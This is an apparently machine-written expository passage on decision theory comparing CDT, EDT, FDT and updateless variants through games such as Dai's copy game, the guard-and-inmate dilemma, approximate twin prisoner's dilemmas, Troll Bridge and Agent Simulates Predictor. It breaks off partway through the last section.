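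MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and agents separately. Under what he calls *global* CDT, we judge acts, characters and rules each by their causal consequences. Submitting to a blackmailer can then be the right act even though the right kind of person would refuse. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same distinction and says that decision theories are theories of rationality, "not of how to program an AI". Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation because they use "rational" only for procedures that our best theory would endorse.

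Global CDT gives people most of what they want from FDT, as long as they evaluate the agent's character early enough. In Nesov's game, an agent that starts to think about its character after the toss finds that becoming someone who pays would only cost it $100. A designer who wrote the program before the toss is in a better position. One suggestion in the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory* builds on this difference by having the agent imagine that its creator had unlimited time to fill in a table with the best output for every possible input. The agent then returns the entry for the input it received. The entry for "heads" is "give $100", because that output had the highest expected value for the creator when the program was written.

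## Copies of one agent that receive different inputs

Choosing a whole policy doesn't help an agent in counterfactual mugging, but it can help when a payoff depends on two of the agent's responses together. Dai found a very simple game of this kind in February 2010, six months after his first post.

Omega copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose the letter A or B. The copies can't talk to each other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same letter.

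Most people see at once that the first copy could choose A and the second B. Dai wanted to know whether a general decision algorithm would find this answer just by considering how its outputs depend on one another. He had assumed that UDT1.0 would, but he concluded from the game that it doesn't.

### One output at a time

Both copies run the same algorithm, *S*. The copy that receives the number 1 compares what would happen if *S*(1) were "A" with what would happen if it were "B". The payoff also depends on *S*(2), so the copy needs an assumption about how *S*(2) would change.

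Suppose the copy with the number 1 assumes that the other copy's choice would match its own. Then A and B tie, because either choice would earn nothing. The copy with the number 2 faces the same tie. If the algorithm breaks ties by taking the earlier letter, both copies choose A and get nothing, as they expected.

Suppose instead that each copy assumes the other's output would be the opposite of its own. Then "A" and "B" are each worth $10, which is again a tie. Both copies break the tie by taking the earlier letter, so both choose A and get nothing instead of the $10 they expected.

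The copy could also treat the other's output as independent of its own, with some fixed probability *p* of being "A". Choosing A is then worth 10(1 − *p*) dollars and choosing B is worth 10*p*. A commenter on Dai's post showed that the copies can win this way. If the first copy is certain that the second will choose B, and the second is certain that the first will choose A, they choose different letters. The commenter required each copy to be certain of the result of each output, and to be right about both the payoff it would get and the payoff it would have got had someone changed its output from outside. Copies with any beliefs that meet these conditions win Dai's game.

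Nesov objected that this amounts to choosing the agent's beliefs because they give the right answer. Dai's "mathematical intuition" is supposed to be a general procedure that works out probabilities from a problem's description. Nothing in this problem's description indicates which copy will choose A, so a good procedure should be uncertain about it.

The commenter's conditions also don't guarantee a good result in other games. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, learns that it is on its second try, and presses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent assigns probability *g* to the other press being green, regardless of what it presses now. Its expected payoff is then 10*g* dollars for green and 5(1 −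 *g*) dollars for red, so it presses red if *g* is below one third.

An agent that is certain it will press red on both tries does so, and gets $5. It meets all three conditions, including the last, since pressing green on only one try would have earned nothing. Its belief is self-fulfilling, like the EDT agent's certainty that it will take the $1 note. But here each comparison the agent makes is sound, and it goes wrong because it only considers changing one press at a time.

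Demski and colleagues add that UDT1.0 would press green every time if it did not know which try it was on, because both presses would then be a single output for a single input. Knowing which try it is on can cost the agent $5, even though this information doesn't affect which colour is best.

### Both outputs at once

UDT1.1 sets its number aside and begins by listing every complete mapping from numbers to letters. In Dai's game there are four.

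| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The second and third rows tie for best. If the algorithm takes the earlier one, it settles on "A for 1, B for 2" and only then looks at its number. The first copy returns "A". The second copy has made the same list in the same order and broken the tie in the same way, so it returns "B".

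There is still a tie, but it is now harmless because the copies use the tie-breaking rule to choose a pair of outputs that already fit together. This requires them to list the policies in the same order, which exact copies will do but programs that are only similar may not.

In McAllister's notation, UDT1.0's mathematical intuition takes an input, an output and a history of how the world programs run, and returns a probability. It has to estimate the algorithm's outputs on every other input from that one output. UDT1.1's mathematical intuition takes only a policy and a history, and the policy already specifies the output for every input. A UDT1.1 agent that remembers its best policy needs to do the calculation only once.

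Policy selection can help even when there is no tie to break. In one example, an experimenter tells each of two copies which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. Both get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does. But a version of UDT1.0 that acts only on proofs has to prove a definite payoff for its own output, and when the instructions differ, that payoff could be $500 or $100. A UDT1.1 agent can easily prove that the policy "always obey" yields $500.

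### The guard and the inmate

The same question arises for the published version of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent and her psychological twin each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains an extra $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does, but they get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and only $1,000 each if both defect. Both run the same function on the same input, so the FDT agent's graph has one node with arrows to both acts. When she supposes that this node returns "cooperate", both twins cooperate under that supposition, so she cooperates.

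*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a post on LessWrong, describes a game in which the twins receive different inputs. Someone copies a deterministic agent, randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role. The guard always gets one point more than an inmate would in the same position.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
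| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

The graph now needs two nodes, one for the function's output on the input "guard" and one for its output on the input "inmate". An arrow runs from the first node to the guard's act and another from the second node to the inmate's act, and both acts have arrows to the payoffs. No arrow connects the two nodes, because a function can return different outputs for the two inputs.

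Under the FDT formula (equation 4 in the paper), the guard intervenes on the first node only. This does not change the probability of the inmate's output, and the guard gets more by defecting whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons in the same way, so both defect, for an average of −0.5 points. Copies that follow the policy "cooperate in either role" average 3.5, so an agent that knew the game was coming would want to follow that policy instead of FDT. This would be an embarrassing result, because Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for advising agents to abandon CDT.

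According to the post, adding a third node for an earlier computation that both outputs depend on doesn't help. Intervening on the guard's output cuts the arrow leading into it, so the intervention doesn't affect the shared computation or, through it, the inmate. An agent that conditioned on its output would keep that connection. With these payoffs, it would cooperate in either role if it gave the two outputs more than a 5/7 chance of matching. But believing that outputs match doesn't help in every game, since in Dai's game it makes both letters look worthless.

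### Which payoff the agent counts

The argument for mutual defection has a gap, because it counts only the guard's payoff when the guard decides, although equation 4 does not condition on the observation. An FDT agent that sees two full boxes still counts the cases in which box B is empty. By the same rule, a copy that learns it is the guard should still count the cases in which it is the inmate. In those cases its twin is the guard, and the twin's act depends on the node the agent intervenes on.

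If each role has a probability of one half, the value of an output for "guard" is the average of the two payoffs:

| Output for "guard" | If the output for "inmate" is "cooperate" | If it is "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 | (−4 + 5)/2 = 0.5 |
| Defect | (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 | (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 |

Cooperating is better in both columns, and the sums for the inmate's output also favor it. So equation 4 leads both copies to cooperate if it is read literally and the prior dates from before the roles were assigned. It leads them to defect if the prior already includes the role, or if the agent cares only about the payoff of the role it turns out to have.

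Policy selection wouldn't make an agent of that second kind cooperate. A guard that counted only the guard's points would rank "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate" highest, because it gives the guard 6 points. An inmate that counted only the inmate's points would prefer "defect as inmate, cooperate as guard", which gives the inmate 5. Each would follow its own part of the policy it preferred, so both would defect.

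In this dilemma, the agent cooperates because it evaluates its options as if it did not yet know its role. It cooperates whether it picks one output or a whole policy. Dai's game and the two buttons are better tests of policy selection because the copies share every payoff. Averaging over roles therefore changes nothing in those games, and an agent that varies one output at a time can still lose.

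### Footnote 7

A reader of the post, Menotim, replied by pointing to footnote 7 of the FDT paper, where Yudkowsky and Soares mention their preference for a version that ranges over policies. The post's author accepted the correction and now limits the claim to the printed formula. The author also suggested how the preferred version might work, with a policy node upstream of all the agent's individual outputs. In the notation of equation 4, this would be

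$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G})=\pi)\big), \qquad \text{then perform } \pi^{*}(x)$$

Here *π* is a complete policy, and the node's name no longer includes the observation *x*. In Dai's game, this agent compares the same four policies as UDT1.1 and gets the $10.

The footnote is a good defence of the theory but not of the formula, because an agent programmed from equation 4 can still end up pressing red twice. The formula also doesn't support one of the paper's claims. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents never expect information to harm them, because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act. That is true of an agent that selects policies, since a policy can ignore any information. But an agent that follows equation 4 can get $5 from the buttons because it knows which try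 it is on, when it would have got $10 without knowing.

When FDT and UDT both select policies, cases with exact copies don't distinguish them. The policy determines what every copy does, so FDT's graph and UDT's probabilities give the same result. Copies that receive different inputs do distinguish the printed formula and UDT1.0 from UDT1.1. The theories' different ways of representing logical dependence matter more when the other player isn't an exact copy.

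### The argument for choosing a policy

Soares and Fallenstein arrive at policy selection by asking how a CDT agent would choose to modify itself. Before being copied, a CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy has reason to rewrite itself so that it will cooperate. After the copying, it would not rewrite itself, because changing one copy has no causal effect on the other.

The agent wants the same thing at both times, but the set of events that it regards as depending on its choice has changed. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences combined with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's optimization target changes as events move into its past. CDT itself recommends preventing this, which the agent can do by choosing a policy at the outset and keeping to it.

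Following a policy need not mean ignoring evidence, as Dai's urn showed. Demski and colleagues use a version of counterfactual mugging to show when the evidence should count. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees several practice tosses before the real one. It must pay $10 on heads, and Omega gives it $100 on tails if it would have paid. There are two ways for Omega to check:

- If Omega asks what the agent would have done after the particular practice tosses it saw, the best policy uses those tosses to estimate the bias. The agent pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
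- If Omega instead pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever the tosses were.

The agent uses the evidence when Omega's prediction takes account of it too.

Soares and Fallenstein also argue that a policy selector can imitate an agent that conditions on its observations, but not the reverse. This is an incomplete argument for UDT1.1 over UDT1.0, because the policy selector differs from the other agent both in not updating and in choosing all its responses jointly. UDT1.0 doesn't update either, so only games like Dai's show what joint choice adds. The argument also assumes that the agent can find the best policy, which is impossible for most agents.

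### The number of policies

For *n* observations and *k* acts there are *k*ⁿ policies, a number that grows very quickly with *n*. With two acts, ten observations give 1,024 policies, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The problem is worse for an agent that acts repeatedly, because it can respond to its entire history. Suppose it chooses between two acts at each of *n* steps and receives a new one-bit observation between steps. A policy must then specify an act for each of 2ⁿ − 1 possible histories, so there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) policies. That is 128 policies for three steps and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten.

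There is no general shortcut for finding the best policy. If predictors can respond to the whole policy, then in some possible world they reward one particular policy and punish every other. An agent that knew only that it was in some world of this kind would have to test the policies one by one. Describing such a world is as hard as searching it, because what happens next may depend on what the agent would do in every other situation.

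A developer can do part of the search beforehand, as training a neural network in effect does, but nobody can check every policy in advance. Demski and colleagues regard this as a reason to doubt UDT1.1 as a model of a powerful agent, which will have to do some of its thinking when a situation arises. They study when an agent would want to keep its decision procedure. A short proof shows that a UDT1.1 agent has no reason to change its procedure if payoffs depend only on behaviour, because a policy that includes rewriting oneself can't beat one that produces the same behaviour without it. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every act, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

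UDT1.0 has to trust its later decisions, but the corresponding proof must also assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, each of that policy's acts, taken alone, also looks at least as good. The button game violates this assumption. Pressing green on both tries is the better policy, but to an agent that expects red, pressing green now looks worse. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself as something closer to UDT1.1.

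Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and replace it in a later proof. In that proof, the agent knows that UDT1.0 will make its other choices but not what they will be. Each act of self-modification can change only one response, and the agent must judge in advance how good its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

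### Improving a policy locally

In the Alignment Forum sequence *UDT1.01* (2024), Diffractor tries to get most of the benefit of policy selection from choices made one at a time. Diffractor planned ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth. By December 2025 the sequence's index listed only the first five, so the method is still an outline.

Diffractor first restricts the worlds the agent considers to those where the probability of each observation is a constant plus a separate contribution from the agent's behaviour in each situation. The effect of acting differently in one situation then doesn't depend on what the agent does in the others. For ten steps with two possible acts and two possible observations at each step, about four million numbers are enough to describe such a world, compared with more than 10³⁰⁰ in the general case. Other worlds often come close to this form for small changes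 to a given policy, much as a curve looks straight from close up.

This restriction also makes it possible to measure how much an act in one situation changes the probability of what happens in another. An influence of 0.03 means switching the act shifts the probability by three percentage points. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, lists four considerations behind a choice. Three are its effects on the future, on the past (through earlier predictions), and on other branches of events. The fourth is a correction for an earlier self's expectation that the later self would choose badly. All but the effects on the future depend on these influences. If the agent thinks predictors seldom respond to what it does in its present situation, it can mostly act on the ordinary consequences.

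But choosing one act at a time can still go wrong in worlds of this simple kind. In one of the sequence's examples, the agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability, *p*, that the agent fights. The expected payoff is

$$(1-p)\times 0.5 + p(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p - p^2$$

This is highest when *p* is one quarter, where it equals 9/16. No fixed choice between fighting and playing safe does better than 0.5.

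Diffractor proposes that the agent keep an estimate of its own policy and ask whether doing slightly more of an act would raise its expected payoff. The agent then takes the act that looks best by this test. Here it fights if it thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise plays safe. If the estimate responds properly to what the agent does, both the estimate and the actual frequency of fighting should settle near one quarter. Diffractor suggests making the estimate with a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what the agent's own program will do, and improves those probabilities as it runs.

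A method like this moves towards a policy that no small change can improve, which may not be the best one. To apply it to Dai's game, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the estimated probabilities of choosing A given "1" and given "2". Choosing A more often for "1" helps if *a*₂ is below one half, and the same holds with the numbers reversed. If the two estimates differ at all at the start and move in small steps, the gap between them grows until one copy takes A and the other takes B. If they start equal, the agent again needs some way to break the tie.

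The result is worse in the button game, where pressing green more often on one try helps only if the agent already presses green more than a third of the time on the other. An agent that starts below one third on both tries will move towards pressing red on both and stay there, earning $5. Diffractor expects such traps to be less of a problem when an agent adjusts its behaviour in very many situations, because gradient methods usually work well in spaces with many dimensions. This hope is based on experience with other problems, and the sequence contains no proof that it holds for this one.

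## Two agents that run similar but not identical programs

Two exact copies of an agent share one policy, even if they receive different inputs, so an agent that chooses its policy determines what both copies do. But two developers who each try to build an agent that follows FDT or UDT will probably write different programs. Whether these agents cooperate depends on how they represent logical dependence.

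In the FDT paper's dilemma between exact twins, an FDT agent cooperates because both twins' acts depend on a single output. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "box B is full". Yudkowsky and Soares credit Lewis with showing in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent.

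### Two approximations of one theory

Real agents can't carry out all the calculations that UDT requires, so they have to take shortcuts, such as estimating expected utility from random samples or using rules of thumb for planning problems too large to solve. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from 2022, considers two agents that take different shortcuts. Each agent has some probability of doing what the ideal theory would recommend. That probability depends on factors such as the agent's computing power, and the two agents' errors are independent.

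In the graph for this game, arrows run from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation, and from each approximation to that agent's act. No arrow connects the two approximations, because they are different functions.

An updateless agent can evaluate a policy *π* in this situation with a counterfactual or with a conditional:

$$\pi_{\text{counterfactual}} = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(S=\pi)\big)$$

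$$\pi_{\text{conditional}} = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid S=\pi\big)$$

Here *S* = *π* means that the agent's own algorithm, including its shortcuts, implements the policy *π*. Both expectations use the agent's beliefs from before it observed anything.

The counterfactual version supposes that its own approximation returns "cooperate" and cuts the arrow from the ideal theory into that node. The opponent's approximation isn't downstream of the node, so its probability of cooperating stays the same. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever the opponent does, so both agents defect and each gets $1,000.

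The conditional version doesn't remove any arrows. If its approximation returns "cooperate", that is evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and therefore that the opponent will cooperate too. This may be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Neither agent observes anything in this game, so updatelessness doesn't affect the result, and an ordinary EDT agent could cooperate for the same reason.

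### How often the choices must match

Let *c* be the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent does, and *d* the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent defects. Then

- cooperating is worth 1,000,000*c* dollars;
- defecting is worth 1,001,000*d* + 1,000(1 − *d*) = 1,000 + 1,000,000*d* dollars.

Cooperating is better whenever *c* exceeds *d* by more than 0.001. If the two choices match with the same probability *q* whichever act the agent chooses, then *c* is *q* and *d* is 1 − *q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 50.05%, the same threshold as for the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem.

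The threshold is so low because the extra payoff from defecting is tiny compared with the gain from mutual cooperation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the choices match with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 2*q* for cooperating and 3 − 2*q* for defecting, so cooperating is better only if the choices match more than 75% of the time.

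We can also calculate how good the approximations have to be. Suppose each agent follows the ideal theory's recommendation with probability *r*, and the agent thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The choices then match with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². With the FDT paper's payoffs, this is high enough once *r* is above about 51.6%. If *r* is 90%, the choices match 82% of the time, which is enough for either set of payoffs.

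But the agent's choice is evidence about its opponent only while the agent is unsure what the ideal theory recommends. If *r* is 90% and the agent becomes more than about 99.99% sure that the theory recommends cooperating, *c* and *d* differ by less than 0.001 and the agent defects. Its choice is then evidence about its own errors and almost no evidence about its opponent. The post's author allows for this by requiring that nothing "screens off" the correlation. This requirement is awkward because learning more about its own theory may lead an agent to stop cooperating.

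The agent also needs a way to estimate *q*. One possible measure is how often two agents give the same answers to a set of Newcomb-like questions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses this measure for language models. However, agents that agree on a questionnaire may still act differently in the game.

### Repairing the counterfactual version

The counterfactual version could still cooperate if the two approximations might turn out to be the same function. Let *e* be the probability that they are. Cooperating gains $999,000 if they are the same and loses $1,000 if they aren't, so the agent should cooperate whenever *e* is above 0.1%. The post accepts this reasoning but considers the probability far too small, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link between the agents' decisions. That is plausible for programs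 written by strangers but less convincing for two programs from the same developer, which could easily have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the same function. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, however, *e* would have to be above one half.

Both agents might instead follow the ideal theory exactly in simple games and approximate it only in harder ones. According to the post, they would then have to draw the line between simple and hard in exactly the same place, because each node in its graph stands for a complete table of situations and acts. Tables that differ in a single entry are different nodes. This requirement seems too strict, since the printed FDT formula intervenes on the output for one input and could arguably ignore differences elsewhere in the table.

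An agent might also reason as if it were the ideal theory and its opponent a noisy copy. Its choice would affect the opponent to the extent that the copy was accurate. The author argues that two such agents would still both defect. Each would expect its opponent to imagine that it was the ideal theory facing another ideal player, and therefore to cooperate, so each would defect to take advantage of this.

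The underlying difficulty is deciding which function the agent should regard as its own. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a predictor's model is imperfect, its dependence on the agent is "weakened, but not eliminated". Their example is two calculators, one of which might suffer a fault. But both calculators are built to add, whereas two approximations of a decision theory are more like calculators built to round differently. Soares and Levinstein also apply FDT to a twin that runs a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, and the post's author objects that they don't explain why that is enough.

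A commenter on the post thinks this takes the rules about logical nodes too seriously. On this view, an agent adds these nodes to its model because they help it predict what happens when it decides, and different agents can reasonably draw them differently. An agent could then use one node for both itself and a similar opponent. This would restore cooperation, but FDT has no rule for deciding when two programs are similar enough to share a node.

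The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor doesn't model the agent. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT, describes a predictor who only sorts people into categories. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the others, she is right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, far above the 50.05% threshold.

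This predictor has no copy of the FDT agent in her mind. If the agent therefore takes both boxes, it usually ends up with less money than one-boxers, and FDT's supporters can no longer argue that FDT makes agents richer. The agent could take one box by supposing that the people whose past choices she studied would also have chosen differently, but *When to take one box, when to take two* calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

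The 2022 post claims only that conditionals are preferable, other things being equal, if one wants an updateless agent to cooperate reliably with similar opponents. It acknowledges that it lacks a firm account of what causation and correlation mean in logic, and a strong argument for the arrows from the ideal theory to its approximations. Agents with little computing power might also overlook the correlation. If developers start from simple principles that their agents later refine, the agents may diverge so much that even the conditional version defects.

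### Troll Bridge

Conditionals have a serious problem of their own, which *Troll Bridge* illustrates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the conditional version treats its output as evidence about another program, but it can also treat its output as evidence that its own reasoning has gone wrong. Sam Eisenstat found the Troll Bridge results, which build on the earlier counterexample in which act 1 yields 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

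An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent:

```
def world():
    if agent() == "cross":
        if PA_is_inconsistent:
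            return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

Like Slepnev's agent, this one takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. Peano arithmetic can then prove that crossing yields −10:

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, it does so only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
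3. Peano arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for crossing. Since the agent does cross, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", that statement is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the agent and the world, so Peano arithmetic can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

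The agent finds this proof and does not cross the bridge. Staying off is excusable, since an agent that acts only on proofs can never prove that its own logic is consistent. It is much stranger that the agent stays off because it is certain that crossing would have led to an explosion.

A version with probabilities makes the mistake clearer. This agent assigns probability one to whatever it can prove. It also uses a form of the chicken rule, crossing at once if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it compares conditional expected utilities and stays off the bridge if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

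Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent would then never cross on the basis of expected utility, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule. If it did, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would yield −10. So by Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and the agent doesn't cross. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, and no matter how unlikely it thought the chicken rule was to apply.

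Intervening on the output would avoid this. The chicken rule operates before the output, so if the agent supposes that it outputs "cross", the probability that the rule caused that output stays small, and crossing has an expected value close to 10. The problem resembles the smoking lesion, with faulty logic in place of the lesion, but it is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the agent being ignorant of its own desires.

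Letting the agent explore at random doesn't help if the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that learns about logic as it goes might cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and never cross again. Dropping the chicken rule would expose the agent to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

One commenter thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, because an agent that proves it should cross has in effect proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. A reply compares this to chess, where a player has to work out where a move leads before judging it insane, and can't assume while working it out that anyone who makes the move is insane.

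Some researchers still find the case for conditionals strong enough to accept them despite this problem. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) argues that someone could always construct a set of bets that loses money for an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, but it still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning".

### Mechanised causal graphs

Much of this dispute is about which variables an agent sets and which arrows lead out of them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs that show both. Each ordinary variable has a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision *D* is the agent's decision rule, written *D̃*.

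In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule (*D̃*) to the decision (*D*) and another runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. The decision and the prediction together determine the payoff. EDT conditions on *D*, so it takes into account the link from the decision back through the rule to the prediction. CDT sets *D*, which cuts that link. FDT sets *D̃*, which changes both the decision and the prediction, and it does not condition on observations.

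For exact twins, the arrows depend on what setting the decision rule means. On a physical reading, it changes the result of compiling the source code in one machine. The twin's rule comes from the same code, but it isn't downstream of the agent's rule. On a logical reading, setting the rule changes how the source code compiles everywhere, so there is an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues use this difference to distinguish three updateless theories:

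| Theory | Expected utility of a rule | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Exact twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless CDT | $\mathbb{E}(U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D}))$, physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | $\mathbb{E}(U \mid \tilde{D})$ | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | $\mathbb{E}(U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D}))$, logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

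The first row shows that policy selection alone doesn't produce cooperation between twins. An updateless CDT agent chooses a whole decision rule without updating on its observations, but it still defects because its choice of rule doesn't cause its twin's. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because the prediction is an effect of its rule in the graph. If the predictor had read the source code before the machine compiled it, this agent would take both boxes, much as the modified CDT agent pays a blackmailer who studied its original code.

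The logical graph has an arrow between the twins because their source code is identical. If the programs differ, changing how one compiles doesn't necessarily change how the other does, which is the problem the 2022 post raises. That post also uses the name "updateless causal decision theory", but for an agent that intervenes on logical variables. This table lists that agent as FDT.

MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the numbers each theory needs. An EDT agent can observe similar agents and record what they do and what they get. A CDT agent needs an experiment that assigns acts to agents at random, run from outside so that no predictor could foresee the assignment. Updateless CDT needs a similar experiment that assigns decision rules. FDT would need an experiment that makes a piece of source code compile differently everywhere at once. Nobody can run that experiment,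 and no one has worked out how to infer its result from observations or ordinary experiments. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causation, and that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn the numbers it needs.

They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only in questionably defined cases such as the smoking lesion. They don't discuss Troll Bridge, which is a stronger reason to distinguish the two theories. They also prefer to classify Dai's UDT with FDT, although Dai intended it to be evidential.

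### Attempts to fill the gap

One response is that FDT needs counterpossibles less often than its supporters think. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) distinguishes two readings of "if my decision algorithm returned 'cooperate'". "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function the agent actually uses, which can't return anything other than what it does. Or it can mean whatever algorithm the agent has, and since the agent might have had a different one, nothing impossible is involved. The second reading suits people, who rarely know their own algorithm, but an artificial agent that can read its source code may have to use the first.

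The second reading works in Newcomb's problem if the predictor would have noticed a different algorithm. It doesn't obviously help with approximate twins, because supposing that one agent has a different algorithm gives no reason to suppose that the other does too.

For agents that do need counterpossibles, Kocurek points to several existing accounts, some of which add impossible worlds to the usual theory of counterfactuals, while others add mathematical nodes to causal graphs. Kocurek's own approach treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean, so an agent can explore it by trying other interpretations. The agent would still have to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek leaves this to context. One suggestion is to train artificial agents to find the causal graphs that earn them the most utility in typical situations.

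The last of three proposals in *Operationalizing FDT* constructs the graph more directly. Roughly, two mathematical facts depend on each other if their shortest proofs share structure, or more generally if the best informal arguments for them do. This works even for an agent that already knows all the facts, so the agent doesn't have to pretend not to know its own output. According to the post, the proposal still needs to be checked against intuitions about logical causation.

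Two approximations of one theory would probably count as dependent by this test, since their calculations overlap. But this dependence wouldn't be enough to make the counterfactual version cooperate. It would cooperate only if there were an arrow from its output to its opponent's, and overlapping calculations may only mean that both outputs depend on the same earlier steps.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes the other way and does without logical causation. It sets FDT aside as hard to formalise for agents that make a series of decisions, and builds on conditionals, which are also what today's predictive models estimate. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain them, so their own acts can be evidence about other agents. For a universe in which the agent has policy *π* and everything else behaves as described by *ν*, the degree of *functional similarity* is

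$$\log \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where *w* is the agent's prior probability. The value is zero if *π* and *ν* are independent. It is positive if they are more likely to occur together than independence would imply, as when another agent shares some of the same code. If it is zero for every universe, the agent behaves like an ordinary one that treats itself as separate from its environment.

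This measure comes in degrees, so it can represent opponents that are similar but not identical. The agent's prior also makes some similarity likely, because a universe in which agents share code is simpler to describe than one in which every agent is different. But according to a footnote, the measure captures any correlation between an agent's policy and its surroundings, whether or not it comes from shared reasoning. It therefore gives the agent no way to recognise a correlation that it should ignore, such as the one between crossing the troll's bridge and having faulty logic.

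## An agent that can out-compute its predictor

When two agents run approximations of the same theory, each can lose its reason to cooperate by becoming too sure of what the theory recommends. Extra knowledge can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor reasons briefly but correctly about the agent, and the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole calculation before choosing. Gary Drescher proposed this problem, known as Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), and Slepnev built a formal model of it in 2011.

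### How extra computing power hurts

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models ASP with two proof searches. The predictor searches all proofs up to some length *N* in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It fills box B if it finds a proof that the agent takes only box B, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, which is weaker than ZFC, but its search is long enough to reproduce every step of the predictor's. It looks first for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first act for which it finds one.

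If both sets of axioms are sound, the agent ends up with $1,000:

1. The predictor's search is a finite calculation, so the agent can carry it out and prove whether box B is full.
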